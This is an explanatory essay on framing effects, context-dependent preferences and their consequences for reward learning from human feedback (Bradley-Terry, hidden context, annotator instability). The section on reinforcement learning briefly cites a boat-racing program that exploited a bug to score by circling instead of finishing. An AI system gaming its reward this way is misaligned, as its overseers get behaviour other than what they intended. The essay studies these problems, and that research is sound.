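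To check for pressure, the researchers also invited students to reconsider answers that were already consistent, and the students changed only 1.9% of them. So students did not revise answers just because they were asked to. But this check can't detect pressure to be consistent, because students had no inconsistency to fix in these answers.

### Breaking a rule on purpose

People may also break a rule for a reason. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) uses choices like the following, in which one random draw determines what both lotteries pay.

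| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Suppose lotteries A and B both offer a 20% chance of €30, but A offers a 42% chance of €9 and B only 38%. A is the better choice under a standard rule. However, someone who chooses A may find that B would have paid €30 more, whereas someone who chooses B can miss out on at most €21. A person who hates regret might therefore choose B without miscalculating.

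Herweg and his co-authors left out the opposite rules, which they thought had made the real ones look too attractive, and let everyone review all their choices. They counted a violation as intentional if a person broke a rule, kept breaking it after the review and did not endorse it at the end. They counted it as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and following it. With 237 students and four rules, they had 948 cases. About a quarter were clear violations of one kind or the other, and 70% of those were intentional.

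This result and Nielsen and Rehbeck's seem to conflict because the two experiments counted different things. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed conflicts only to people who had already accepted the rule. Under Herweg and colleagues' definition, a student who never accepted a rule and changed nothing in the review broke it intentionally, even if she only wanted to finish the session. The share of mistakes therefore depends a good deal on the experiment's design.

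Bernheim's test counts a choice as a mistake only if there is evidence of what the person misunderstood. A student who multiplied the odds of a two-stage gamble wrongly, and changes her answer after seeing the correct odds, clearly made a mistake by this test, so respecting her means going by her revised answer. The test is not met when a student changes an answer because a rule on the screen looks official. It is harder to apply to the coffee mug, where a student can see that her prices as a seller and as a chooser conflict but has no calculation to check.

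### What a frame can tell the listener

People who choose differently in different frames may be responding sensibly to what each frame suggests. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, point out that two descriptions can be logically equivalent without being equally informative. If a listener can infer something relevant from the speaker's choice between them, the wording "leaks" information that the sentence does not state.

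*Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2018) reviews evidence that people's choice of wording is informative. For example, people are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it used to be full, and to describe a new treatment by its survival rate if more patients survive with it than with the old one.

Suppose a doctor quotes the survival rate for 80% of treatments that are safer than the usual alternative and 40% of those that are riskier, and quotes the death rate for the rest. If a treatment is equally likely to be safer or riskier, a patient who hears a survival rate should think it 67% likely to be safer, which is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4). A patient who hears a death rate should think it only 25% likely, which is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6). The two patients may have heard logically equivalent figures, but neither has reasoned badly in reaching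 a different conclusion.

Defaults can be informative too. In one study that McKenzie and colleagues describe, people who heard that policymakers had made organ donation the default were more likely to think that the policymakers approved of donation and were donors themselves. In another, people who favoured donation were much more likely to make it the default when they imagined setting the policy. So people who treat a default as a recommendation are often right about what the policymaker thinks.

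The options on offer can also provide information. In an experiment by Christopher Hsee, participants proposed salaries for two programmers who would work in an invented language. One had better grades but had written only 10 programs in the language, while the other had written 70. The programmer with better grades got the higher salary when people saw each candidate alone, and the more experienced one did when they saw both. Someone who has never heard of the language can't tell whether 10 programs is a lot until she sees a candidate with 70.

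In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) tested whether such inferences can produce a framing effect by dividing the process between different people. They asked 414 students in San Diego to imagine recruiting basketball players for a college team, and described one player's performance as "quite unusual". Some students read that he had made 40% of his shots, and others that he had missed 60%. The students rated his value to the team from 0 to 10, with averages of 4.93 for "made" and 3.42 for "missed".

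Another group read the same descriptions but estimated a typical player's record instead of rating this one. On average, those who had read "made" estimated that a typical player makes 42% of his shots, while those who had read "missed" estimated 49%. The researchers then gave each student in a further group one person's estimate and a description of the player that stated both how many shots he had made and how many he had missed. Students whose estimate came from someone who had read "made" rated the player 5.50 on average, while the rest rated him 4.46. The wording was the same for everyone in this last group, yet the difference in their ratings was about two thirds as large as the original framing effect.

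So inferences about what is typical are enough to produce a framing effect. This doesn't prove that they usually do, because the last group received a figure that ordinary readers might never have thought about. A second experiment provides some further support, since people who knew a lot about basketball, and so had less to learn from the wording, were less affected by it. However, *The Role of Attention in Attribute Framing* (2018) presents evidence that attention and the pleasant or unpleasant associations of words contribute to these effects. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) think that implicit meaning can explain several classic framing effects. Both explanations could be partly right, since a word like "survival" can be pleasant as well as informative.

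When people respond to information, their beliefs may differ between frames while what they want stays the same, so there is no need to look for a purified preference behind their choices. But their inferences can still be wrong. Leong and colleagues assigned the wording at random, so it carried no information about the player. A doctor's wording is equally uninformative if she quotes survival rates out of habit, and her patients may reasonably draw a false conclusion from it. To respect their choices, she should tell them directly how the treatment compares with the alternatives and whether she recommends it. McKenzie and colleagues favour this kind of help over nudges towards a particular option.

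Listeners also have some defence against misleading frames. When experimenters gave speakers and listeners conflicting interests, the speakers stopped choosing frames consistently and the listeners stopped drawing different conclusions from different frames. This should help a customer who distrusts a salesman more than it helps a patient who trusts her doctor.

### People who have not made up their minds

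Read and van Leeuwen found that hungry employees ordered more chocolate for the following week, which neither a misleading frame nor a helpful one explains. Ariely and his co-authors found that the last two digits of people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for goods such as a keyboard. It is unlikely that anyone takes those digits as a clue to the keyboard's quality, so this finding is some of the best evidence that people often have no settled valuation.

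Later experiments have made that evidence look weaker. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, used a similar procedure and found very weak effects on how people valued ordinary goods and none on how they valued lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the experiment with the unpleasant sound and found a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. People may well be unsure what a keyboard is worth to them, but it seems an arbitrary number does not always determine the value they give it.

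People sometimes defend choices they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Some who missed a swap explained their choice by features that only the rejected face had. In a 2014 follow-up study, people who had accepted a swapped photograph were more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again.

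The result shows that people can sincerely explain a choice with reasons they didn't have when they made it. So when Thomas defends the decision he reached under his doctor's framing, his reasons are weak evidence that he had a settled preference beforehand. The result doesn't show that participants chose between the faces arbitrarily, since someone can find one face slightly more attractive and then forget which it was.

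Some of the best evidence for unsettled preferences comes from the experiments on mistakes. When Benjamin and colleagues asked students why they had revised an inconsistent answer, the students chose "I made a mistake when I first chose" 46% of the time, but 38% of the time they said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. When students declined to rank options they had ranked in a circle, the most common reason was that they didn't know what they preferred (46%). They said the options were equally good only 15% of the time.

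If the students had been uncovering settled preferences, their final answers on the two visits should have agreed much more closely than their initial ones. Among students who faced the same sums of money both times, the initial answers agreed 72.5% of the time and the final answers 77.7%, even though students had removed nearly two thirds of their inconsistencies. Their attitudes to risk could have changed within a month, but it seems more likely that some of them resolved their inconsistencies one way on the first visit and another way on the second.

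One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants described something similar. This person had found the choices that broke the rule hardest to make, and eventually changed them all to follow the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck's method counts these changes as corrected mistakes, but the participant may have been using the rule to settle questions that were still open. In that case, the new answers deserve respect because the participant chose to settle the questions that way, and a decision to drop the rule would have deserved as much respect.

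### How much context matters

This would all matter less if context rarely changed what people chose, but the framing effect in the disease problem has replicated fairly well. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the problem with 36 groups of participants, more than 6,000 people in all. The effect was about 0.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 in the original. For a choice between two options, this means the framing shifted choices by roughly 30 percentage points instead of 50. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, also describe the framing effect as highly robust.

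The evidence on nudges is much weaker. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging*, combined more than 440 estimates from over 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so an average of published results tends to be too high. When Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for this in a reply, *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*, the estimate fell to 0.04. They noted that the results varied widely, so some nudges may work even if the average one does not.

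DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided much of this problem in *RCTs to Scale* by obtaining the complete records of two large American organisations that design nudges for government agencies. Across 126 trials with more than 23 million people, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. If the nudges didn't lead anyone to do the opposite of what the agency wanted, a typical nudge by these organisations changed the behaviour of one or two people in every hundred.

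The results do not show that only one or two people in a hundred have context-dependent preferences. Many nudges are reminders or letters that give people information, and these are not contexts in the sense used here. A letter may also fail because people never read it. Defaults can have much larger effects. Automatic enrolment, for example, raised membership of a pension plan by 37 percentage points. Still, the results count against the idea that a clever designer can make most people choose almost anything.

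Itamar Simonson reaches a similar conclusion by another route. By inherent preferences he means ones that are stable and exist before anyone asks about them, even if the person is unaware of them. *The Synthesis of Preference* largely agrees, and adds that most experiments measure immediate effects without checking whether they last. It also describes a formula that Simonson and Amos Tversky proposed for combining the two kinds of preference:

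*V*(*x*, *S*) = *v*(*x*) + *θ* *g*(*x*, *S*)

Here *x* is an option and *S* is the set of options on offer. *v* is the option's value to the person regardless of what else is available, *g* is the value it gains or loses from the comparison, and *θ* determines how much the comparison counts. If *θ* is small, most choices will be the same in every setting. Even some well-known context effects require a stable *v*. For example, adding an inferior option can make a similar, better one more popular, but only if people already prefer more of a good feature to less.

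Simonson's own example shows how hard it is to test for inherent preferences. He immediately liked a pillow in a shop, and saw this as a sign that he had always been disposed to like such a pillow. But something about the shop could also have made him like it without his noticing. *The Synthesis of Preference* suggests that people often come to a choice with a disposition towards some broad quality, such as comfort or speed, and work out on the spot which product offers it. For example, someone may always have wanted a faster computer without having a view about processors.

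If so, Simonson's case fits well with Thoma's account of desires about attributes. Someone who wants a faster computer will rarely choose a slower one at the same price, however the shop arranges them, but if one computer is faster and the other is lighter, she might easily choose either.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To tell mistakes, information and unsettled questions apart, researchers would have to vary what people know and the order in which they reconsider their choices. Suppose people choose between two free training courses and then take the one they pick. Employers value one certificate more, but fewer people pass that course. In one frame, people read how many pass each course, and in the other, they read how many fail. Everyone chooses once in each frame, a few weeks apart.

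Before choosing, half of them learn the usual pass rate for such courses and that a coin toss determined the wording. Anyone who chooses different courses in the "pass" and "fail" versions sees both of her answers together, and the researchers check that she understands the figures. She can change either answer, keep both or say that she doesn't know. The researchers randomise which version she reviews first.

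| Why people switch | After learning that the wording was random and what pass rate is usual | After seeing both answers | If they had reviewed the versions in the other order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | They still switch | They identify a misunderstanding and correct it | Same final answer |
| Information | They mostly stop switching | Few conflicts remain to review | Same final answer |
| Unsettled question | They still switch | They decide, keep both answers or say they don't know | Often a different final answer |

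The most important test is to vary the order of review, because it's hard to tell from existing experiments whether someone has found her preference or has just formed one. Suppose 70% of those who review the "pass" version first settle on the harder course, compared with 45% of those who review the "fail" version first. If the groups are otherwise alike, at least 25% of people would have settled on a different course if they had reviewed the versions in the other order. That would be hard to explain if they were all correcting mistakes.

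Equal percentages would not prove the opposite, because people choosing at random would also produce them. The researchers could therefore bring everyone back after a month and offer a similar pair of courses, as Benjamin and colleagues did with investments. People who had corrected a mistake should usually choose the same kind of course again.

The researchers would also have to rule out indifference, which they could do by adding a small payment to one of the courses. Someone who finds the courses equally good should then take the one with the payment in either frame. But as with Raskoff's undecided student, a small payment may not settle the choice for someone who hasn't yet worked out how much an impressive certificate is worth to her.

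## How learning from choices depends on the setting in which they are made

An experimenter who wants to know why someone switched between two options can ask them again, explain the wording and change the order in which they review their answers. Engineers who train AI systems on human choices seldom do this. They usually collect many answers, most given once and in a single setting, and infer what people want so that a machine can act on it. This is called value learning, and it relies on the same inference from choice to preference that the mug and disease experiments put in doubt.

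### From behaviour to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually learns to act so that the total is high. Someone has to decide what earns the reward, and this is easy to get wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions a boat-racing game in which a program never finished the course, because a bug let it score highly by crashing round in circles.

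Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that a person's behaviour would maximise, so nobody has to write the reward by hand. If a commuter takes the coast road every day although the motorway is ten minutes faster, the algorithm infers that something about the coast road is worth more than ten minutes to her. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces this approach to the economists' idea of revealed preference.

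Since people sometimes miss the best option, most methods assume only that they are more likely to choose better options. These methods make the probability of a choice proportional to exp(*βU*), where *U* is the option's expected utility and *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better one. At *β* = 0 she chooses at random, and as *β* grows she almost always picks the best. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even expert behaviour does not fully determine the reward. Roughly, it can't reveal a bonus gained on entering a place and lost on leaving, because the bonus would never change her route. This ambiguity does little harm if we only want to know which route suits her, but errors that aren't random do more.

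Nobody can demonstrate every good answer that a chatbot might give, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of answers, and engineers fit a reward model, a function that scores any answer, to these comparisons. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. To get from comparisons to scores, they generally use a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the rewards of two answers, the probability that someone chooses A is

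*e*^*r*(A) / (*e*^*r*(A) + *e*^*r*(B)),

which is the same as saying that

ln(probability of choosing A / probability of choosing B) = *r*(A) − *r*(B).

The left-hand side is called the log-odds. The chance of choosing A is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. The engineers pick the rewards that make the annotators' answers most probable. With a single pair of options, this sets the difference in reward equal to the log-odds of the observed shares.

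*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) points out that the usual procedure also assumes annotators reveal the same rewards regardless of framing or context. Slovic called this description invariance and procedure invariance, and found that both often fail.

### The disease problem as training data

Suppose engineers train an AI system to advise health officials, using answers to Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem as feedback. The reward model receives each person's choice of programme but not the wording they read. Let *r* be the reward of the sure programme minus that of the gamble.

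If everyone reads the "saved" version, 72% choose the sure programme, and *r* is ln(0.72/0.28), or +0.94. If everyone reads the "die" version, 22% choose it, and *r* is ln(0.22/0.78), or −1.27. When a share *p* of the answers comes from the "saved" version, the share choosing the sure programme is 0.22 + 0.50*p*.

| Answers from the "saved" version | Share choosing the sure programme | Reward difference *r* |
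|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72% | +0.94 |
| 70% | 57% | +0.28 |
| 56% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 47% | −0.12 |
| 0% | 22% | −1.27 |

The programme that the system learns to favour switches when the "saved" version supplies 56% of the data. An engineer who raised that share from 50% to 70%, perhaps by editing a web form, would therefore reverse the learned preference, although nobody's views had changed. Collecting a million more answers in the same mix would only make the estimate for that mix more precise.

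The middle row is also misleading because a difference of zero ought to mean that the programmes are equally good. The formula gives the same zero when people are firmly divided, when their choices change with the wording, and when they haven't decided. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some people may have no view to report. The distinction between being undecided and judging the programmes equal matters once the options change slightly. If the sure programme saved one more person, a reward model that had scored the two equally would now rank it higher, but people who are undecided in the way Raskoff describes would probably stay undecided. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list utilities that take a range of values as one way to represent such incomplete preferences. Here the range would run from −1.27 to +0.94 and, like Bernheim and Rangel's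 method, would leave the programmes unranked.

Wording is only one part of the interface. Given the reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found, a system that learned from people's choices could favour one bet, while a system that learned from the prices they gave could favour the other. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) concludes that measuring preferences is a problem of interface design first and modelling second. It compares rating scales with rankings, and all the interfaces it presents let people answer "I don't know".

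What a reward model learns may even depend on whether annotators are asked to pick the better answer or the worse one. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that reward models' sensitivity to pleasant and unpleasant words depended on whether the prompt asked for the greatest or the worst thing ever. It suggests that if annotators only ever pick the better answer, the resulting reward models may distinguish well among good answers but poorly among harmful ones. This explanation is a conjecture, but engineers could test it simply by asking some annotators to pick the worse answer.

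### Two observations and three unknowns

An obvious repair is to record the wording and give each version its own bias, as economists do when they add a bias to a purified utility. Then

*r* + *b*(saved) = 0.94 and *r* + *b*(die) = −1.27.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives a difference of 2.21 between the two biases, so we can measure how much the wording matters. But the two equations have three unknowns, and every value of *r* fits them.

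| Assumption | Bias of "saved" | Bias of "die" | Reward difference *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "saved" version is neutral | 0 | −2.2 | +0.94 |
| The "die" version is neutral | +2.2 | 0 | −1.27 |
| The biases cancel out | +1.1 | −1.1 | −0.16 |

A third wording would add one equation and one more unknown. Assigning the wordings at random makes the estimate of the gap trustworthy, but it doesn't show which wording, if any, is neutral. Saying that the biases cancel is as much an assumption as the other two, even though it looks like a compromise between them. It gives a slightly different answer from pooling equal numbers of both versions (−0.12), because averaging log-odds differs from averaging shares.

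In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) proves a more general result by allowing for attention as well as bias. In this model, the log-odds of a choice equal a default tendency plus the product of the reward difference and the annotator's attention to it. An even split between two answers may mean that they are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way that is hard to notice. Any combination of rewards and attention levels can fit the data perfectly if the default tendencies are set to account for the remainder. Neither more comparisons nor a larger reward model can remove this ambiguity.

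Engineers can tell from inconsistent choices that something other than the reward is at work, but some biases cause no inconsistency. Xing shows that if annotators prefer concise answers equally in every comparison, the Bradley-Terry formula can still fit their choices perfectly, with the preference for concision built into the reward. Goldin and Reck encountered the same problem with people who make one mistake consistently across frames.

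### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann had already shown how deep the problem goes. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. Suppose a student picks the sure programme when she reads "saved" and the gamble when she reads "die". At least four accounts predict exactly what she does:

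- She wants to save some people for certain, but the word "die" drives her to gamble.
- She is perfectly rational, and what she wants is to choose the sure programme under one wording and the gamble under the other.
- She wants the opposite of everything she chooses, and is perfectly bad at getting it.
- She wants nothing, and chooses out of habit.

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here, if an account's simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The last three accounts add only a line or so to a description of her behaviour. The sensible account adds much more, such as how strongly each word affects her and when. Whatever the sensible account is, an account that reverses both her goals and her competence is about as simple, so we can't use simplicity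 to distinguish what she wants from its opposite.

Part of the argument is informal. Simplicity depends on the programming language, and the claim that sensible accounts are complex is a conjecture, supported by evidence such as how hard it is to say why an irrelevant number affects bids for chocolate more than bids for wine. But the basic ambiguity doesn't depend on this conjecture, and neither watching the student in more situations nor acting cautiously necessarily removes it. Whatever a machine does on her behalf, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes the result fall short of the best possible one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

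To get any further, we need assumptions about what people want, or about what counts as reasoning well, that observation alone can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and compare the need for them to Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". People constantly make such assumptions about each other. For example, when a chess player leaves her queen undefended, her opponent doesn't conclude that she wanted to lose it.

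Some normative assumptions are hard to dispute, so the result is less bleak than it sounds. Most people would agree that an answer counts for more if the person understood the numbers. If readers of the disease problem take "200 saved" to mean at least 200, the engineers should add the word "exactly" and use the new answers. This applies Bernheim's test for a mistake to training data. The test doesn't help with people who understand both versions and still switch their answers, and for them every value of *r* in the table remains possible.

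Experiments can also reveal more than passive records if we know what kind of bias to look for. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers people who learn more from good news than from bad. Such a person in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased person in another where the rewards have a different scale. An observer can't tell them apart just by watching, but may be able to by deliberately changing the environment. However, the method assumes that learning more from good news is a bias rather than just how some people prefer to live.

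### When nobody records the setting

Most training data contain no record of the annotator's mood, the time of day or what she had just read. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects the answers but isn't an input to the reward model "hidden context". Their term is broader than "context" as used so far, since it includes differences between people and differences in the task. They prove that when annotators compare every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry formula ranks options by their average win rate against the others, which is a voting rule called the Borda count.

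The results can be odd, as an example based on one of Xing's shows. Suppose answer A to a medical question is the best of three but uses technical terms, so annotators only slightly favour it over B and C. B and C are in plain English, and anyone can see that B is better than C.

| Comparison | Winner | Share of annotators |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | 60% |
| A or C | A | 60% |
| B or C | B | 88% |

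A wins both of its comparisons, with an average of 60%. B loses to A but beats C so easily that it averages 64%, so it gets the highest reward. Without C, A would have come first. Xing also found a sign of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. The votes contained more cycles than chance would produce, and no single set of rewards can represent a cycle.

The Borda count also doesn't measure how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot learns from students who say whether they want to see information about a grant for low-income families. If 80% are well off and find the information a slight nuisance, while the other 20% can't afford college without the grant, the chatbot learns to leave the information out. The same could happen with one person's answers if she usually asks for restaurant tips when she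 has plenty of money and only occasionally when she is nearly broke. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

One proposal is to give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. A wide range can alert engineers to hidden context, meaning factors that affected people's choices but are missing from the data. The method was tested on a dataset in which some annotators had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its range reduced this to 13%, and the model was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers.

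The normative assumption here is that the least favourable context should count most, which is sensible when one of the contexts is a judgement about harm. In the disease problem, it would favour the gamble, because the gamble trails by at most 0.94 in its less favourable wording, while the sure programme trails by 1.27 in its own. Anyone who could find a sufficiently unflattering description of an option could then get it rejected.

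### Telling the reward model about the setting

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, prefer to make the context explicit. They draw on the economist Amartya Sen, who calls a value judgement "basic" if it should hold in all conceivable circumstances. Most judgements about a chatbot's answers are not basic. For example, the better explanation of why the sky is blue depends on whether a physicist or a five-year-old is asking. Pitis and colleagues show that the error in a reward model is at most the sum of two parts, one from misjudging which answer is better in a given context and one from guessing the wrong context. If the model judges well within a given context, it makes sense to work on identifying the context.

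To test this, they had GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, write more than 20,000 examples in which the better of two answers reverses when the context changes. A small reward model that didn't see the context picked the answer labelled better 51% of the time, which is close to guessing. With the context, it did so 87% of the time, and further training raised this to 98.5%.

These contexts differ from the ones in the experiments, though. A reader's age bears on which explanation is better for her, so in Lecouteux and Mitrouchev's terms it is a relevant property, not a context property. If engineers gave the reward model the wording of the disease problem in the same way, it would learn to score the sure programme 0.94 higher than the risky one when the question is worded in terms of people saved, and 1.27 lower when it is worded in terms of deaths. The system's advice to an official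 would then depend on how she phrased her question. That amounts to consumer sovereignty, under which what is better for someone changes with the frame. An engineer who rejects this has to decide which features should affect the model's scores. She can't decide by checking how well the model predicts choices, since both relevant and context properties improve its predictions.

Pitis and colleagues suggest weighting contexts by their probability when the context is uncertain. With equal weights for the two wordings, this method gives −0.16, the same value as assuming that the biases cancel.

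More recent models separate the context from the options in greater detail. *DeepHalo* (2026) extends Simonson and Tversky's formula by dividing an option's utility into a part that doesn't depend on the other options and further parts for the influence of each other option, each pair of them, and so on. An engineer who assumes that comparisons distort choices could keep only the context-free part. This would discard what people learn when comparisons are informative, as they were for the people who proposed programmers' salaries in Hsee's experiment.

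Stanford's *Whose Preferences?*, a set of slides for a course on machine learning from human preferences, gives the example of an AI system learning from reviewers of scientific papers. One reviewer has plenty of time and another writes at midnight after a 60-hour week, so the length of their reviews is a poor measure of how much they know or care. The slides propose subtracting an amount proportional to a reviewer's workload from her score for a paper. This treats her rested judgement as the real one, which seems fair. But the amount is the same for every paper she reads, so it can explain why she is harsher when tired but not why she might reverse the order in which she would rank two papers when rested.

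In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach and trust one setting over another. They prefer votes on Reddit comments to annotators' answers because annotators want to look respectable. An annotator asked to judge suggestions for relaxing television, for example, might pick a nature documentary over *Love Island*. Li and colleagues' model scores comments for 19 attributes, such as humour, politeness and respect for tradition, and learns how much weight each Reddit community gives to them. This is close to Thoma's picture of people who combine desires about attributes. Across 45 communities, the model was 46.6% more accurate than OpenAI's GPT-4o at predicting which comments got more votes.

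The annotator may be showing off, but she may also be saying what she would like to watch more of. Treating votes as people's actual preferences favours what Joe wants in the cafeteria over what he wants in front of the mirror. That is the right choice for predicting what a community will applaud, but using it in an assistant that is supposed to help someone run her life requires a justification other than predictive accuracy.

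### Modelling the error

Another approach is to describe how people really decide. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) studied people who chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Their model first simplifies each fact about a patient and then adds up the results. Using it, they found, for example, that one participant cared about whether a patient had any dependants and gave little extra weight to a second child. The model predicted about 90% of choices in both studies they used. A standard statistical method did almost as well (90% and 89%), so accuracy alone gives little reason to prefer one account of people's reasoning to another.

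The model's axioms contain its normative assumptions, one of which is that the order in which the two patients appear must not affect the choice. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that real people violate this axiom, and that their axioms describe an ideal way of deciding. Few participants would object to ignoring the order. But the model keeps the participant's shortcut about dependants as though it were part of his moral view. He may believe that a second child makes no difference, or he may have been saving effort on a long series of questions. His choices fit both explanations, and the simplest way to find out which is right is to show him the rule and ask whether he agrees with it.

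In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) use a language model to estimate how likely it is that a bias influenced each comparison. They lower *β* for comparisons that seem biased, so that these have less effect on the reward. They explicitly assume that people have true preferences behind the ones they express. In their tests, the trained systems favoured biased answers less often, even though three quarters of the training labels were biased.

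Their test questions had right answers, however. In one famous problem, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and most say that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The disease problem has no such answer, and the result depends on what the language model regards as bias. Suppose half of the answers come from each wording, and the engineers ignore suspicious answers entirely:

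| Answers treated as biased | Share choosing the sure programme among the rest | Reward difference *r* |
|---|---|---|
| The sure programme under "saved" | 17% | −1.57 |
| The gamble under "die" | 77% | +1.21 |
| Both of these | 44% | −0.24 |

The 44% in the last row is Goldin and Reck's figure for consistent choosers, calculated a different way, and it depends on the same assumption that nobody switches in the opposite direction. The figures in the other rows are even further apart than those for the two original wordings. Horter and colleagues also had to use 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the language model when it mistook the unbiased answer for the biased one. Whoever writes those labels supplies the normative assumption. A probability textbook would be enough to label the Linda problem, but no textbook has the answer to the disease problem.

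### Teaching people to answer as the formula expects

Engineers can try to influence people to choose the way the formula assumes, instead of changing the formula to match how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simple driving game. Each move subtracts one point, a coin adds one, and reaching the goal adds 50. Participants learned these rules and then compared short clips of a vehicle's path.

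People can judge short clips of behaviour in at least two ways, by the score so far or by the quality of the decisions. Suppose that in three moves one vehicle collects two coins but drives away from the goal, while another collects nothing and heads straight for it. The first has the better score (−1 against −3), but the second has made better decisions. If people choose the second for that reason, a reward model that assumes they compare scores will learn the wrong rewards from their choices.

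Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make participants' answers fit one assumption or the other. Showing the relevant number next to each clip worked for both, as did teaching participants to calculate it. When participants had to apply the training to a new game, it still worked for scores but not for decisions, probably because the calculation was tiring. Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers significantly towards scores, but asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. These groups had only nine people each.

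Answers that fit the assumption better often led to better reward models, but not always. Participants trained to compare scores did so faithfully, but the rewards that the engineers derived from their answers led to worse driving than those derived from untrained participants' answers. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question designed to encourage one way of judging significantly encouraged a different one. So the wording of a question can be useful, but designers can't always predict its effect.

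All these interventions assume that people have a fixed reward and change only how they express it. In the game this is true by design, because the participants had just learned what everything was worth. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also left out the answers of people who said they couldn't tell. This makes sense when everyone knows the rules, but with real preferences those people may be the ones who haven't made up their minds.

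Nobody has taught the people in the disease problem how to weigh saving some people for certain against a chance of saving everyone. Engineers could train them to multiply the number of lives saved by the probability of saving them, and their answers would no longer depend on the wording. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so the trained annotators would presumably split evenly and the difference in reward between the programmes would be zero. The data would be consistent, but they would reflect the rule the engineers taught. An annotator who studies the rule and adopts it as her own has settled the question for herself, but a reward model fitted to her answers can't distinguish her from someone who is only following instructions.

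## How stable the human judgments used to train AI are

An annotator who has no opinion about an answer still has to give it a score, and a reward model learns from that score as readily as from a considered one. The simplest test of stability is whether people answer a repeated question the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated questions in two existing datasets, and another team repeatedly asked people the same moral questions over up to two weeks. Both found that answers change, but it is harder to establish why.

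### Similar prompts, different scores

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 language models. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Up to four models answered the opening message. The conversation continued with the model the participant rated highest, which then gave two answers to rate at each turn.

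The other dataset contains judgments of harm. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate 150 prompts on a scale from 0, illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, illustrated by one about trafficking children. They chose many borderline prompts because they wanted to study disagreement.

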